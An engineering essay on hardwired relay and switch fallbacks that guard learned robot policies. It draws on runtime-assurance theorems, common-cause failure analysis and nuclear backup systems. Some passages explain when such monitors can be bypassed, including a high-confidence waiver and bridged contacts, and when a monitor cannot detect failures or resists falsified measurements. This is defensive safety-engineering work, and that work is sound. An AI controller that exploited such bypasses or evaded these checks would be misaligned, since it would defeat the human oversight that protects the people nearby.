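A reset button beside the kitchen arm would at least make someone look at the arm before restarting it. A counter could lock the arm after three trips in a day until a technician unlocked it with a key. But a technician called out for the tenth false trip that month may bridge the contacts with wire. Reducing false trips therefore helps preserve isolation as well as convenience.

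### Limits that run on the policy's own computer

Many robots have much less isolated protection. *Hardware Safety Layers*, a guide to deploying learned policies on a G1 humanoid, puts a safety program between the policy and the motor driver. Despite the guide's title, most of this layer is C++ code on the robot's computer. It rejects commands that are not finite numbers, keeps joint targets within range, limits how fast they can change, and holds a safe target if commands stop arriving. A separate operator stop disables the motors.

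Some of these checks catch a bad command before the robot moves, which a limit switch cannot do. But a computer crash could stop both the policy and the checks. The checks also get their joint limits from a configuration file that the policy's deployment tool produces. The guide recommends this over copying the numbers by hand. It avoids typing errors, but it makes the policy and the checks share a setting, so if the file gives the wrong limit for the elbow, the safety program will enforce it.

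Early Simplex systems had a similar weakness. *S3A* (2012) explains how Bak and colleagues addressed it by moving the trusted controller and the switching logic to a dedicated FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits, separate from the main processor. According to *Software Fault Tolerance for Cyber-Physical Systems via Full System Restart* (2018), faults and restarts on the main processor then no longer affected the trusted controller or the switching logic.

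Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, ran a neural controller and its safety monitor on one chip because separate computers add size, weight and power consumption. A hypervisor, a small program that lets separate operating systems share hardware, divided the chip into two sides. Each side had its own processors and memory, and the hypervisor reserved memory bandwidth so that neither could deprive the other of it. The safe side handled the sensors, the motors, the monitor and the backup controller. The two sides still shared the chip itself, the hypervisor and some memory for exchanging data. In tests on a rotary pendulum and a wheeled rover, the backup controller coped with unsafe behaviour from the neural controller.

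This design may be better isolated than a badly wired relay whose only input is a speed signal from the policy's computer, because the monitor reads the sensors directly. Software can also protect against hazards that relays cannot represent. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) fits an ellipsoid around a moving object and adjusts the arm's commands to keep several of the arm's links away from the object.

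### Keeping the safety argument when the policy changes

Developers retrain policies often, and repeating the whole safety analysis each time would be expensive. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (Wan, Xie et al., 2026) proves a theorem about when the analysis doesn't need to be repeated. The theorem concerns a policy behind a gate, which has a set $\hat A_t$ of permitted actions at each step $t$. If the policy proposes an action in the set, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the fallback takes over.

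An action is viable in state $x$ if it causes no violation and leaves the fallback able to work afterwards. In the notation of the Simplex rule, the next state must still lie in $R$. $V(x)$ is the set of viable actions in state $x$. The theorem has three main conditions.

1. There is no bypass. Every action of the policy goes through the gate, and the policy has no other way to reach the actuators or enlarge the permitted set.
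2. The gate is sound. Every action in $\hat A_t$ must be viable, including those that the policy seems unlikely to choose. Let $\alpha_t$ be an upper limit on the chance that the set contains a non-viable action at step $t$.
3. Engineers have shown in advance that viable actions and timely use of the fallback are enough to prevent a violation. Let $\eta$ be an upper limit on the chance that this does not hold during a run.

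Then, for every policy,

$$\Pr(\text{violation by step } T) \le \sum_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t + \eta.$$

If the gate is sound at every step and the engineers' argument holds, each action is either viable or replaced by the fallback in time, so no violation occurs. A violation therefore requires at least one of these conditions to fail, so its probability is at most the sum of their separate probabilities of failing. This proof also requires a technical condition that always holds when the number of possible actions is finite.

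The policy does not appear on the right-hand side of the bound, so developers can retrain or replace it without changing the bound. The bound holds even for a policy that has access to the robot's true state and picks the worst permitted action. A worse policy will still cause more interventions and finish fewer tasks. Simplex is a special case in which the monitor has the exact state and applies a fixed rule, so every $\alpha_t$ is zero and only $\eta$ remains.

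Wan and colleagues also proved that soundness is necessary for limiting the chance of a non-viable action, because if the set contains even one such action, some policy could always pick it. A statistical test that checks each proposal separately can fail this condition if the policy is allowed to keep trying. Soundness is not strictly necessary for safety, since a non-viable action may happen to do no harm.

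### Which conditions relays could meet

Relays suit the no-bypass condition because if all power for the motors and brakes goes through the fallback's contacts, no command can get around them. Wan and colleagues' example of a hidden bypass is a rule that waives the check when the policy reports high confidence, which corresponds to the parallel contact on the kitchen arm. They also describe a harmless use of the policy's information, in which its suggestions can only shrink the permitted set, which corresponds to the series contact. Their theorem covers a single gate, so the arm should have one trip circuit that opens all its contacts together. Separate circuits that could stop one joint and leave another running would need a new analysis.

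Soundness costs more. A relay does not examine commands. While its contacts are closed, it permits everything the motors can do, so even the worst possible command has to be viable. Suppose a speed switch trips the arm at 0.25 metres per second and a limit switch must stop the hand before it reaches the person. The motors keep their power for 0.1 seconds after a switch opens, and the brakes then slow the hand by 5 metres per second every second. If the hand kept a steady speed until the brakes acted, it would need about 3 centimetres to stop. But a faulty policy might command full acceleration just as the switch opened. At 5 metres per second squared, the hand would reach 0.75 metres per second and travel

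$$0.25(0.1) + \tfrac12(5)(0.1)^2 + \frac{0.75^2}{2(5)} \approx 0.106 \text{ metres}.$$

The designer has to place the switch more than three times as far from the person, and the arm loses that much working space. The sensors must also be able to distinguish dangerous states from safe ones. The same paper proves that if they cannot, no gate can be both reliable and useful.

Relay logic has no random element, so while it works, it adds only its sensors' errors to $\alpha_t$. But welded contacts and stuck parts can create the bypass that the theorem rules out. An engineer can account for them by adding the probability of such a fault to the bound. At the earlier rate of one dangerous fault per million hours, this adds about 0.009 for a year of operation, or 0.000008 for an eight-hour day that begins with a successful test.

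The third condition depends on what the fallback does after a trip. For the kitchen arm, engineers would have to show that locking the brakes is enough, which is easier when the arm is lunging than when it has already pinned someone's hand. The bound also covers only the violations they define. If they define a violation as excessive speed, the bound doesn't cover harm from tea that the arm pours slowly.

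Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence*, propose measuring this gap by the share of critical hazards that have at least one barrier that does not rely on the learned policy. Suppose a robot arm's critical hazards are excessive speed, an elbow out of range, a pinned hand and spilled tea. Relays with a speed switch and a limit switch cover the first two. Engineers mainly need to renew the safety evidence for those two when the relays, their sensors, their timing or the arm's surroundings change. For the other two, every new version of the policy may invalidate the evidence. Yang and colleagues caution that the share does not measure the remaining risk, since a barrier can still fail.

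Even for the two covered hazards, a new policy can weaken the protection by leading people to bypass the relays. In the theorem, extra stops only reduce performance. But if a retrained policy trips the relays ten times a day and a technician bridges the contacts in response, the no-bypass condition no longer holds. Developers who retrain the policy can keep the existing wiring analysis, but they should compare the number of trips before and after retraining.

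## Whether the two layers would fail on different occasions

The third premise is that the hardwired logic does not tend to fail on the same occasions as the policy. Isolating the two layers cannot guarantee this, because the same situation may be hard for both.

Suppose the kitchen arm's fallback has a sensor that shines a beam of light and stops the arm when the light reflects off a hand. Steam from the kettle weakens the reflection and also fogs the policy's cameras. In the table, which uses invented figures, steam is present during 1% of tasks. The second row gives the chance that the sensor would miss a hand.

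| | Steam | No steam | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy moves dangerously | 20% | 0.1% | 0.30% |
| Fallback misses the hand | 50% | 0.1% | 0.60% |
| Both | 10% | 0.0001% | 0.10% |

Both layers fail together on 1 task in 1,000, whereas multiplying their overall failure rates would give 1 in 56,000. When the policy fails, the fallback also fails about a third of the time, although it would miss only one hand in a thousand when tested in a dry kitchen.

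Within each of the first two columns, the layers fail independently. The dependence appears only when steamy and dry tasks are counted together. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors*, analysed this effect for programs written by separate teams. Let $\theta_A(x)$ be the chance that layer $A$ fails in situation $x$, and $p_A$ its average over all situations, with the same notation for $B$. Then

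$$P(\text{both fail}) = p_A\,p_B + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The covariance is positive if situations that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software*, pointed out that it can also be negative. If each layer is strongest where the other is weak, the two fail together less often than independent layers would.

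The designer therefore has some control over premise three through the choice of sensors. A centrifugal speed switch on a motor shaft works equally well in steam, in the dark and with a mug the policy has never seen. It can fail for other reasons, such as dried grease, but these have little to do with what makes a policy fail. Hand detection is harder to make independent of the cameras, because most ways of detecting a hand at a distance depend on the same air and light. The designer could still send a light beam across the arm's path to a receiver, and let the arm run only while the receiver detects the beam. Steam thick enough to block the beam would then cause a false trip, stopping the arm instead of leaving it running unprotected.

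### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested software engineers' hope that separately developed programs would fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification without working together. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After each had passed 200 acceptance tests, Knight and Leveson ran all of them on a million random inputs.

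Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were correct more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would predict only about 126 such inputs if failures were independent. Two of the inputs each caused eight programs to fail.

Some students made the same mistake of comparing the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is mathematically correct but can fail when the computer rounds its numbers. Other mistakes differed from one another but caused failures on the same awkward inputs.

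Three programs taking a majority vote would still have failed about 19 times less often, on average, than a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the group would have failed several hundred times less often than a single program.

A relay circuit and a neural network differ far more than two student programs do, and a circuit that does no arithmetic cannot make a rounding error. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how strongly their failures would be linked. It does show that engineers can't assume the two layers fail independently just because different people built them. The engineer who places the limit switches and the team that records the training data may both assume that the tea drinker will sit in the chair beside the arm. Both layers could then fail when a child reaches in from the other side, because the training data includes no such case and no switch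 protects that space.

### Two relays with one cause of failure

The same problem arises between the two channels of a safety relay. Vibration might loosen both sets of terminals, or a technician might fit two relays from the same faulty batch.

Engineers usually allow for this with a common-cause share, $\beta$, the fraction of a channel's dangerous faults that also disable the other channel. With $\lambda$ for the rate of hidden dangerous faults and $T$ for the time between proof tests, as before, the probability of failure on demand is

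$$\text{PFD} \approx \frac{\big((1-\beta)\lambda T\big)^2}{3} + \frac{\beta\lambda T}{2}.$$

The first term covers separate faults in the two channels, and the second covers shared faults. Squaring the one-channel PFD, $\lambda T/2$, would give the first term a coefficient of 1/4 instead of 1/3. That is too low when a technician tests both relays on the same day, because their chances of being faulty then rise together until the next test, even if $\beta$ is zero. Testing them half an interval apart would reduce the coefficient from 1/3 to 5/24.

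A single relay that has one dangerous fault per million hours and is tested yearly has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.0044. Adding a second relay changes this probability.

| $\beta$ | Two separate faults | Common cause | Total | Demands that fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000026 | 0 | 0.000026 | 1 in 39,000 |
| 1% | 0.000025 | 0.000044 | 0.000069 | 1 in 14,500 |
| 5% | 0.000023 | 0.000219 | 0.000242 | 1 in 4,100 |
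| 10% | 0.000021 | 0.000438 | 0.000459 | 1 in 2,200 |

With a share of 5%, the common-cause term is more than nine times the term for independent faults. A third relay of the same kind would hardly help, since shared faults alone would still give a failure probability of about 0.0002. Using relays from two makers, mounting them in different places, and having two people check the wiring would help more.

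These figures describe an average demand, so they apply to the arm only if its relays are no more likely to be faulty when the policy misbehaves than at other times. This seems a fair assumption for most wear, because a weld that formed months earlier does not depend on the camera images the policy is now processing. Heat is a possible exception, since it could both slow the policy's computer and make a relay stick.

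### A backup that may have no design faults

To multiply two failure rates, an engineer has to show that the failures are independent, which is very hard for rare events. *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) offers a way around this difficulty. It considers a complex channel $A$, which everyone expects to fail occasionally, and a backup $B$ so simple that it may have no design faults. In place of $B$'s failure rate, it uses the probability that $B$ is imperfect, meaning that $B$ would fail on at least one demand.

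Let $p_A$ be the chance that $A$ fails on a random demand and $p_B$ the chance that $B$ is imperfect. If $B$ is perfect, the two never fail together. If it is imperfect, assume the worst, which is that it fails whenever $A$ does. Then

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le P(A \text{ fails and } B \text{ is imperfect}) = p_A\,p_B.$$

The multiplication is valid because $B$'s perfection does not vary from one demand to the next. A difficult situation can make $A$ fail, but it cannot put a design fault into $B$. The sensor that misses hands in steam does not lower the bound, because its designer knows that it is imperfect. Therefore $p_B = 1$, and the bound is the policy's own failure rate of 0.3%.

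A small relay circuit is a reasonable candidate for perfection. The two-handed press has four inputs and one bit of memory, so an engineer can check all 32 combinations, which nobody could do for a policy that takes in camera images. But $p_B$ has to cover the circuit as wired. The relay circuit at Clapham Junction was sound as drawn, but the way it was wired made it deadly. A repair can also introduce a fault, so $p_B$ needs to be estimated again after each repair.

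Suppose the policy would drive the arm too fast on 1 task in 1,000, and engineers put the chance of a design or wiring fault in the speed-limit circuit at 1%. The bound is

$$0.001 \times 0.01 = 0.00001,$$

or 1 task in 100,000. To support the figure for the policy with 95% confidence, the developers would need about 3,000 representative tasks without an overspeed. Demonstrating 1 in 100,000 directly, by testing the whole system, would take about 300,000. After retraining the policy, they would have to repeat the 3,000 tasks but could keep the 1%.

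The 1% is a judgement. For an arm that makes 20 cups of tea a day, or 7,300 a year, there is a 99% chance that the circuit never lets an overspeed through and a 1% chance that it lets through as many as seven a year. Averaged over both cases, the bound is one unprotected overspeed every 14 years, which is easy to misread as the rate for any one arm. If a manufacturer puts the same circuit design into 10,000 arms, a fault in that design affects them all.

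Relays also wear out, however good the design. If $h$ is the PFD from random hardware faults, and those faults are independent of the policy's failures, the bound becomes

$$P(\text{both fail}) \le p_A\,(p_B + h).$$

With one relay, $h$ is 0.0044 and the bound is 14 overspeeds per million tasks. Adding a second relay, with the 5% common-cause share, lowers the bound only to 10, because most of the remaining risk comes from the 1% doubt about the design. If better checking cut that doubt to 0.1%, the bound would be 5.4 with one relay and 1.2 with two. The money for a second relay may therefore be better spent first on having another person check the design.

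So far, $p_A$ and $p_B$ have been treated as known. An assessor may be unsure of both for the same reason, such as the possibility that one mistaken idea about the kitchen shaped both layers. Littlewood and Rushby add the probability of such a shared flaw to the bound, assuming that both channels always fail when the flaw is present. Even a 1 in 10,000 chance of a shared flaw would raise the bound in the example from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 9,000.

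A circuit that is "perfect" by its specification can still fail to protect against a hazard the specification leaves out. For example, a circuit that always trips at 0.25 metres per second is a perfect speed limiter, but it won't trip if the robot pours tea slowly. The circuit is certainly imperfect for that hazard, so $p_B$ is 1 and the relays do not reduce the risk.

### The reactor that had to add a system without computers

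The closest working precedent for hardwired logic behind a complex controller comes from nuclear power. In a written answer recorded in Hansard (1989), a minister said that Britain's Sizewell B reactor would have a computer-based primary protection system against all faults and a non-computerised secondary system covering only "the less unlikely faults".

The French companies EDF and AREVA later proposed the UK EPR, a reactor now under construction at Hinkley Point C in Somerset. In their original design, all the control and safety systems used software. The main protection system ran on a computer platform called Teleperm XS, and a second set of protective functions ran on another, SPPA-T2000. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024), this worried the British regulator because the same company had originally developed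 both platforms, so they might share a bug that could disable both lines of protection.

The detailed objections are in the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013). The regulator found the design too complex and too interconnected. Systems of a lower safety class could send signals to the main protection system, contrary to normal British practice. The regulator also judged that the reliability claims would be "very difficult if not impossible to substantiate". French and Finnish regulators joined it in a public statement of concern.

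EDF and AREVA's own study showed that reducing their claims to more credible figures would push the plant's estimated risk close to or beyond the regulator's basic safety levels. So when they reduced the claims, they also added a third system, the non-computerised safety system (NCSS), to take over if both computer platforms failed.

| System | Original PFD claim | Revised PFD claim |
|---|---|---|
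| Teleperm XS | 0.00001 | 0.0001 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| NCSS | – | 0.001 |
| Product, if fully independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The last row is calculated by multiplication, and it shows that the NCSS made up exactly for the reliability that the designers could no longer claim for the software. Multiplying is valid only if the three systems are independent, so the regulator asked for evidence that they were.

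Communication was the easiest part to fix. EDF and AREVA removed the two-way network links between the main protection system and systems of lower class, and kept only links that carry data outwards. A few hardwired inputs remained, and they had to justify each one. EDF and AREVA's *PCSR* (2012), the safety report for the design, describes a similar rule for the NCSS, which sends alarms and status to the operators' computers over a one-way link. On the kitchen arm, a relay contact could signal to the policy's computer that the fallback had tripped, without giving the computer a way to send anything back.

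### What the reactor's systems still shared

Other dependencies were harder to see because they lay outside the logic. EDF and AREVA's first paper on independence did not demonstrate it. The power supplies and the air conditioning that cools the electronics were among the areas that needed more work. If two cabinets lose their cooling, both can fail even if only one contains software. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation, further study led to significant changes in the power supplies and air conditioning, and the new air conditioning then needed its own control systems.

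Sensors were a bigger problem, because for many protective actions all the safety systems relied on the same plant measurement, such as a particular pressure. EDF and AREVA replied that in most of these cases no suitable second measurement existed. They agreed to look for sensors that measure the same quantity by different physical principles, as at Sizewell B, where some pressure sensors use strain gauges and others detect the movement of a magnetic core.

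EDF and AREVA also decided, provisionally, to let the NCSS and the SPPA-T2000 system share sensors and the modules that process the sensors' signals. If the logic of the two systems were independent, both would fail on 1 demand in 100,000. But the companies' method allows no claim better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single sensing channel. If the shared sensors failed that often, the pair would fail on about 1 demand in 9,000, almost always because of the sensors. The companies promised to consider three separate sets if detailed calculations showed that sharing was too risky.

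The plant has four parallel divisions, and a protective action needs votes from two of them. To guard against a common fault, the designers originally put one type of signal-processing module in two divisions and a different type in the other two. If every module of one type failed, the other two divisions could still trigger the action. But if one of those two was out of service for maintenance, only one vote would remain and the reactor would not get its protective action. The designers rearranged the modules to avoid this.

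A similar question arose about priority modules. These select which system's command reaches a pump or valve, so several systems depend on them. EDF and AREVA introduced two types, neither containing software, and the regulator asked for more analysis of what would happen during maintenance.

The kitchen arm has similar problems, since its relays and computer may share a cabinet and fan, and two relay channels may release the same brake. Oil on that brake's friction plate would defeat both channels, even if their relays were different. Loss of power is less of a worry because the arm's de-energise-to-trip circuit stops the arm when power fails. The NCSS cannot rely on this as fully, because its internal signals trip on loss of power but its final outputs need power to act. The regulator required a study of what a power failure inside the system would do.

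### Solid-state circuits in place of relays

The NCSS is a precedent for protection without a stored program, but apparently not for relays. Its hardware platform, UNICORN, uses what the Office for Nuclear Regulation calls dynamic logic, built from digital and analogue components. EDF and AREVA say a clock signal helps reveal failures during normal operation. These are features of solid-state electronics, and no published description mentions relays in the logic. UNICORN's computerised parts record data and raise alarms but do not carry out the safety functions.

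In dynamic logic, a healthy signal keeps switching on and off. A component that sticks in either state stops the pulses, and the circuit can treat their absence as a fault. A welded relay contact may go unnoticed until the next test or demand. For a robot that must detect hidden faults quickly, dynamic solid-state logic could be a better choice than relays.

The boundary between fixed and programmable logic is not always clear. An FPGA, the configurable chip used in some Simplex systems, does not run an ordinary program, but an engineer sets up its circuits with design software. In the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Design Information for Non-Computerised Safety System Required*, the regulator was willing to consider such chips for the NCSS, but would have expected extra evidence, including an independent assessment, because they are programmable.

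UNICORN still needed a long test programme, even though it has no software. It is the first platform of its kind, and the French company TechnicAtome developed it specifically for Hinkley Point C. The Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Hinkley Point C* describes an inspection in September 2024, when engineers had tested version 2.0 of the NCSS to find problems before the final version, 2.1, went through full factory acceptance tests. The inspector was satisfied overall but wanted two weaknesses fixed first, one in a tool that generates checksums for tracing test scenarios and reports, and one in how engineers verified the scenarios. A relay with decades of service has an advantage here, although a new circuit made from such relays would still need testing.

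Other customers may buy the platform. Framatome's *Diversified, non-computerized I&C Solution (aka UNICORN platform)* offers it as a backup for digital safety systems in many types of reactor, and notes that some regulators expect or strongly encourage a backup without computers. The change was expensive, though. The company building Hinkley Point C lists the control architecture among the groups of design changes that most affected the plant's cost and schedule.

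### Hardwired protection in the Rolls-Royce reactor

For the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor, the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Step 2 assessment of Control and Instrumentation* (2024) describes a hardwired, non-programmable protection system in the highest safety class, with a target PFD of 0.0001, and a programmable protection system in the class below, with a target of 0.001. In the EPR, by contrast, the main computerised system has the stricter target and the hardwired system is the backup.

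The programmable system will sometimes act first. It can shut the reactor down in a way that makes restarting easier, and the simpler hardwired system is the backup if that shutdown fails. A robot could use the same order. Software might stop the arm gently, keeping the cup level, and relays would cut the power if the arm was still moving too fast.

If the two reactor systems are fully independent, they will both fail on 1 demand in 10 million. The designers plan to use different technologies from different manufacturers, and different measurements where practicable. Data will flow only from the higher safety class to the lower. Rolls-Royce SMR had made a preliminary comparison of the two systems, but the regulator wanted it extended to the sensors, actuators, supporting services and operator actions. These are largely the places where the EPR's hidden dependencies were found.

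In its 2024 assessment, the regulator called the hardwired system a strong basis for independence, but Rolls-Royce SMR had not yet chosen a platform, so it was still undecided whether the circuits would use relays or solid-state parts. The Office for Nuclear Regulation expected to finish assessing the whole reactor design in December 2026. According to World Nuclear News' *Prototype aseismic bearing completed for Rolls-Royce SMR* (2026), the company signed a contract in April 2026 to begin design work for three reactors at Wylfa in Wales, with a final investment decision due in 2029. It will therefore be years before anyone can check the claim of independence against the hardwired system's operating record.

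## What a hardwired detector can and cannot sense

The designers of the UK EPR often had no second way to measure the quantities a safety system relied on. The designer of a robot's fallback layer has a similar difficulty with the fourth premise, that hardwired logic can sense the policy's dangerous failures. If the layer's sensors miss half of these failures, it cannot respond to that half, even if its circuit is perfect.

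### Sensors that need no program

Simple devices can open a contact when a position, speed, force or temperature passes a set value, when someone is present, or when a computer stops sending signals. On the kitchen arm, they would do the following.

| Quantity | Device | Stops the arm if | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Limit switch on the elbow | The elbow straightens too far | Dangerous movements within the permitted range |
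| Speed | Centrifugal switch on a motor shaft | The arm lunges | Tea poured slowly |
| Force | Slipping clutch with a slip switch | The hand presses hard on something | A light touch with a scalding cup |
| Temperature | Thermostat in the gripper | The gripper holds a hot cup | A hot drink in an insulated mug |
| Presence | Floor mat or light beam | A child comes up to the far side of the counter | Harm to the person already in the chair |
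| Silence | Watchdog relay | The policy's computer crashes | Wrong commands that arrive on time |

Suppose the upper arm and forearm are each 40 centimetres long, so the hand can reach 80 centimetres from the shoulder. A limit switch that opens when the elbow is bent by less than 83 degrees keeps the hand within 60 centimetres, ignoring stopping distance. But this limit applies in every direction, so the arm loses 44% of the area it could reach. A second switch on the shoulder, wired in parallel with the elbow switch, can restore much of that area. It closes only while the arm points away from the chair, so the elbow can straighten where nobody is sitting.

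Each spinning weight in a centrifugal switch pulls outwards with a force $m\omega^2 r$, where $m$ is its mass, $r$ its distance from the axis and $\omega$ the shaft's speed in radians per second. At the set speed, this force overcomes a spring and trips the switch. When the straight arm swings its hand at 0.25 metres per second, the shoulder turns only three times a minute. A 10-gram weight 2 centimetres from the axis would then pull with about 0.00002 newtons, far too little to trip a switch. On the motor side of the gearbox, where the shaft turns a hundred times faster, the same weight would pull with 0.2 newtons. The switch therefore has to go on the motor shaft, but there it cannot detect the arm falling after a gear breaks.

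In a slipping clutch, a spring presses discs together so that they turn as one until the torque passes a set value. If a robot arm weighs 5 kilograms and its centre of mass is 40 centimetres out from the shoulder, the clutch needs about 20 newton-metres just to hold the arm level. If the clutch is set to slip at 30 newton-metres, the robot's hand can push upwards with about 13 newtons but downwards with 62, because gravity then adds to the motor's torque. The clutch therefore gives less protection against a downward push, which could pin a person's hand to the counter. With a counterweight that balances the arm, the designer could set the clutch to 10 newton-metres and limit the push to 12.5 newtons in both directions. The clutch limits only a steady push, because the force of the first blow also depends on the arm's mass and speed.

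On an air-powered arm, a pressure switch can do this job, because a cylinder's force is its pressure times its piston area. At 2 bar, a piston of 5 square centimetres pushes with 100 newtons.

Many thermostats use a strip of two metals that expand by different amounts when warmed, so the strip bends and opens a contact. The strip takes time to warm, and in a gripper holding a cup of tea, it senses the temperature of the cup's outer surface, not of the tea. A thermostat on a motor can detect that a policy keeps pushing against an obstacle, because a stalled motor overheats, but it reacts far too late to protect a trapped hand.

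A safety mat contains two metal plates that touch when someone steps on it. The designer can wire it like a railway track circuit, so that the arm stops when the plates touch and divert current from a relay, or when a wire breaks. The mat would be useless under the tea drinker's chair, because the arm could never run while that person was sitting there. On the far side of the counter, it could detect an approaching child.

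A light beam there would have to be well away from the arm. In the worst case from the earlier stopping calculation, the arm accelerates for 0.1 seconds after the trip and then brakes for another 0.15. A child's hand moving at 2 metres per second covers half a metre in those 0.25 seconds. A beam near the chair would also trip whenever the arm reached through it to deliver the tea.

### A relay that drops out when the computer goes quiet

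A watchdog relay stays pulled in only while the policy's computer keeps sending it pulses. Each pulse tops up a capacitor, which feeds the relay's coil. The circuit responds only to changes in voltage, so an output stuck permanently on has the same effect as one stuck off. If the pulses stop, the capacitor drains through the coil and the relay drops out after

$$t = RC\,\ln\frac{V_0}{V_d},$$

where $R$ is the coil's resistance, $C$ the capacitance, $V_0$ the starting voltage and $V_d$ the voltage at which the relay drops out. A coil of 1,000 ohms, a capacitor of 200 microfarads and a relay that drops out at 30% of the starting voltage give 0.24 seconds. That suits a policy that sends a chunk of actions every 0.13 seconds, because the relay tolerates a slightly late chunk but drops out if one is missing altogether. At 0.25 metres per second the hand moves another 6 centimetres in that time,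 before the brakes begin to act.

It is better to send one pulse each time the computer finishes a new chunk than to use a background timer, which may keep sending pulses after the policy has crashed. However, a program working from a frozen camera image would still produce chunks on schedule, so the pulses would continue.

The pulse line runs from the policy's computer into the fallback layer, so the watchdog's contact has to be wired in series with the other protective contacts.

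A watchdog cannot show whether the commands are right, because its only evidence comes from the computer it is supposed to check. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) analyses a similar problem in mobile-phone networks run partly by learned controllers. A monitor that reads only the messages of the programs it watches has no information that an attacker cannot reach, so it cannot tolerate even one corrupted channel. A faulty policy is not usually an attacker, but the watchdog relay also lacks outside evidence.

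### Confident mistakes and slow ones

The switches and the clutch measure what the arm is doing and receive no information about the policy's goal. This helps when the policy is confidently wrong. Suppose it mistakes the person's hand, lying on the counter, for a coaster and assigns nearly all its probability to setting the cup down there. A fallback that tripped only when the policy was uncertain would not prevent this. The clutch responds to torque regardless of the policy's confidence.

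The clutch slips only after the force on the hand reaches 12.5 newtons, and an error that stays below every threshold never causes a trip. If the wrist tilts the cup at 2 degrees per second, a speed switch is unlikely to open, but a cup 8 centimetres wide, filled to 1 centimetre below the rim, would start to spill after 7 seconds, at 14 degrees.

A tilt switch, another simple sensor, could catch this slow pour. Inside it, a steel ball rests on a pair of contacts and rolls off them at, say, 10 degrees. The ball also moves if the hand accelerates sharply, which is useful because the same acceleration makes the tea slosh. The relay in the earlier example allows a slow pour only because it lacks such a sensor.

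A tilt switch that stops a robot arm from pouring milk into someone's lap would also stop it from pouring milk into a mug at the same wrist angle. The danger depends on what is underneath. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (2024) gives the similar example of a robot that should not carry a cup of water over a laptop but may carry a dry sponge along the same path. The paper notes that robot safety filters often use only geometric limits, such as keeping the arm clear of obstacles. Its system adds a three-dimensional map of labelled objects and a large language model to work out which combinations are dangerous. A relay circuit could enforce a resulting limit, but it has no practical way to identify the object below as a laptop.

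### Cold water and scalding coffee

Suppose the gripper holds a cup of either cold water or scalding coffee of the same weight, and the policy commands a fast swing past the person. A good fallback would allow the swing with water, which would only be a nuisance if spilled, and block it with coffee, which could cause a serious burn.

Wan and colleagues proved a limit, involving three numbers, on how well any fallback can do this. They also proved when developers can replace a policy without redoing its safety analysis.

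- $\alpha$ is the chance that the fallback allows the swing when the cup holds coffee.
- $b$ is the chance that it blocks the swing when the cup holds water.
- $\delta$ measures how well the sensor readings distinguish the two cups. For any set of readings, compare its probability with water and its probability with coffee. The largest difference is $\delta$, which statisticians call the total variation distance. It is 0 if every reading is equally likely with either cup, and 1 if the two cups never give the same reading.

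The theorem is

$$\alpha + b + \delta \ge 1.$$

The proof is short. The fallback decides from its sensor readings, so "the fallback allows the swing" is an event that depends only on those readings. Its probability is $1-b$ with water and $\alpha$ with coffee. By the definition of $\delta$, these two probabilities cannot differ by more than $\delta$, so

$$1 - b \le \alpha + \delta,$$

and rearranging gives the theorem. A fallback that sometimes tosses a coin has the same limit, because the coin behaves identically with both cups.

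If the only sensor measures weight, then $\delta = 0$ and the two error rates add up to at least 1. The fallback can only allow every swing, block every swing, or guess, no matter how many times it weighs the cup.

Now suppose the designer adds a temperature sensor to the gripper. On 30% of grips it touches the cup properly and identifies hot and cold perfectly. On the rest it measures the air and gives the same reading for both cups, so $\delta = 0.3$. If the designer accepts unsafe approvals at most 1% of the time, then

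$$b \ge 1 - 0.01 - 0.3 = 0.69.$$

The fallback must block at least 69% of the safe swings. To block exactly 69%, it would have to allow every swing with a definite cold reading and a random 1 in 70 of those with an unclear reading. An ordinary relay circuit is deterministic, so it would allow only the swings with a definite cold reading and block 70%.

Most sensors would do worse than this at the same $\delta$. For example, a thermometer's readings might scatter in a bell curve around a different average for each cup. If the two averages are 0.77 standard deviations apart, $\delta$ is again 0.3, but keeping unsafe approvals to 1% means blocking 94% of the safe swings, because even the coldest readings sometimes come from coffee. Averaging 27 independent readings would reduce the blocked share to 5%, but the errors may not be independent. If the mug is insulated, every reading will be misleading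 in the same way.

The theorem is less novel than it may look. It rests on a textbook result, given in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023), that any test between two hypotheses must sometimes err unless the two essentially never produce the same data. Wan and colleagues do not claim to be the first to study the case $\delta = 0$, which control theorists had studied in the 1980s. Their contribution is to apply the trade-off to a fallback layer and quantify partial distinguishability.

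A computer that used the same sensors as the relays would have the same limit. Al-Eryani proves a related result for monitors under attack. If an attacker can falsify too many of a monitor's measurements, they can make a safe sequence of events and an unsafe one produce identical readings. The monitor must then either interrupt the safe sequence or miss the unsafe one, even if it has a perfect model and unlimited computing power.

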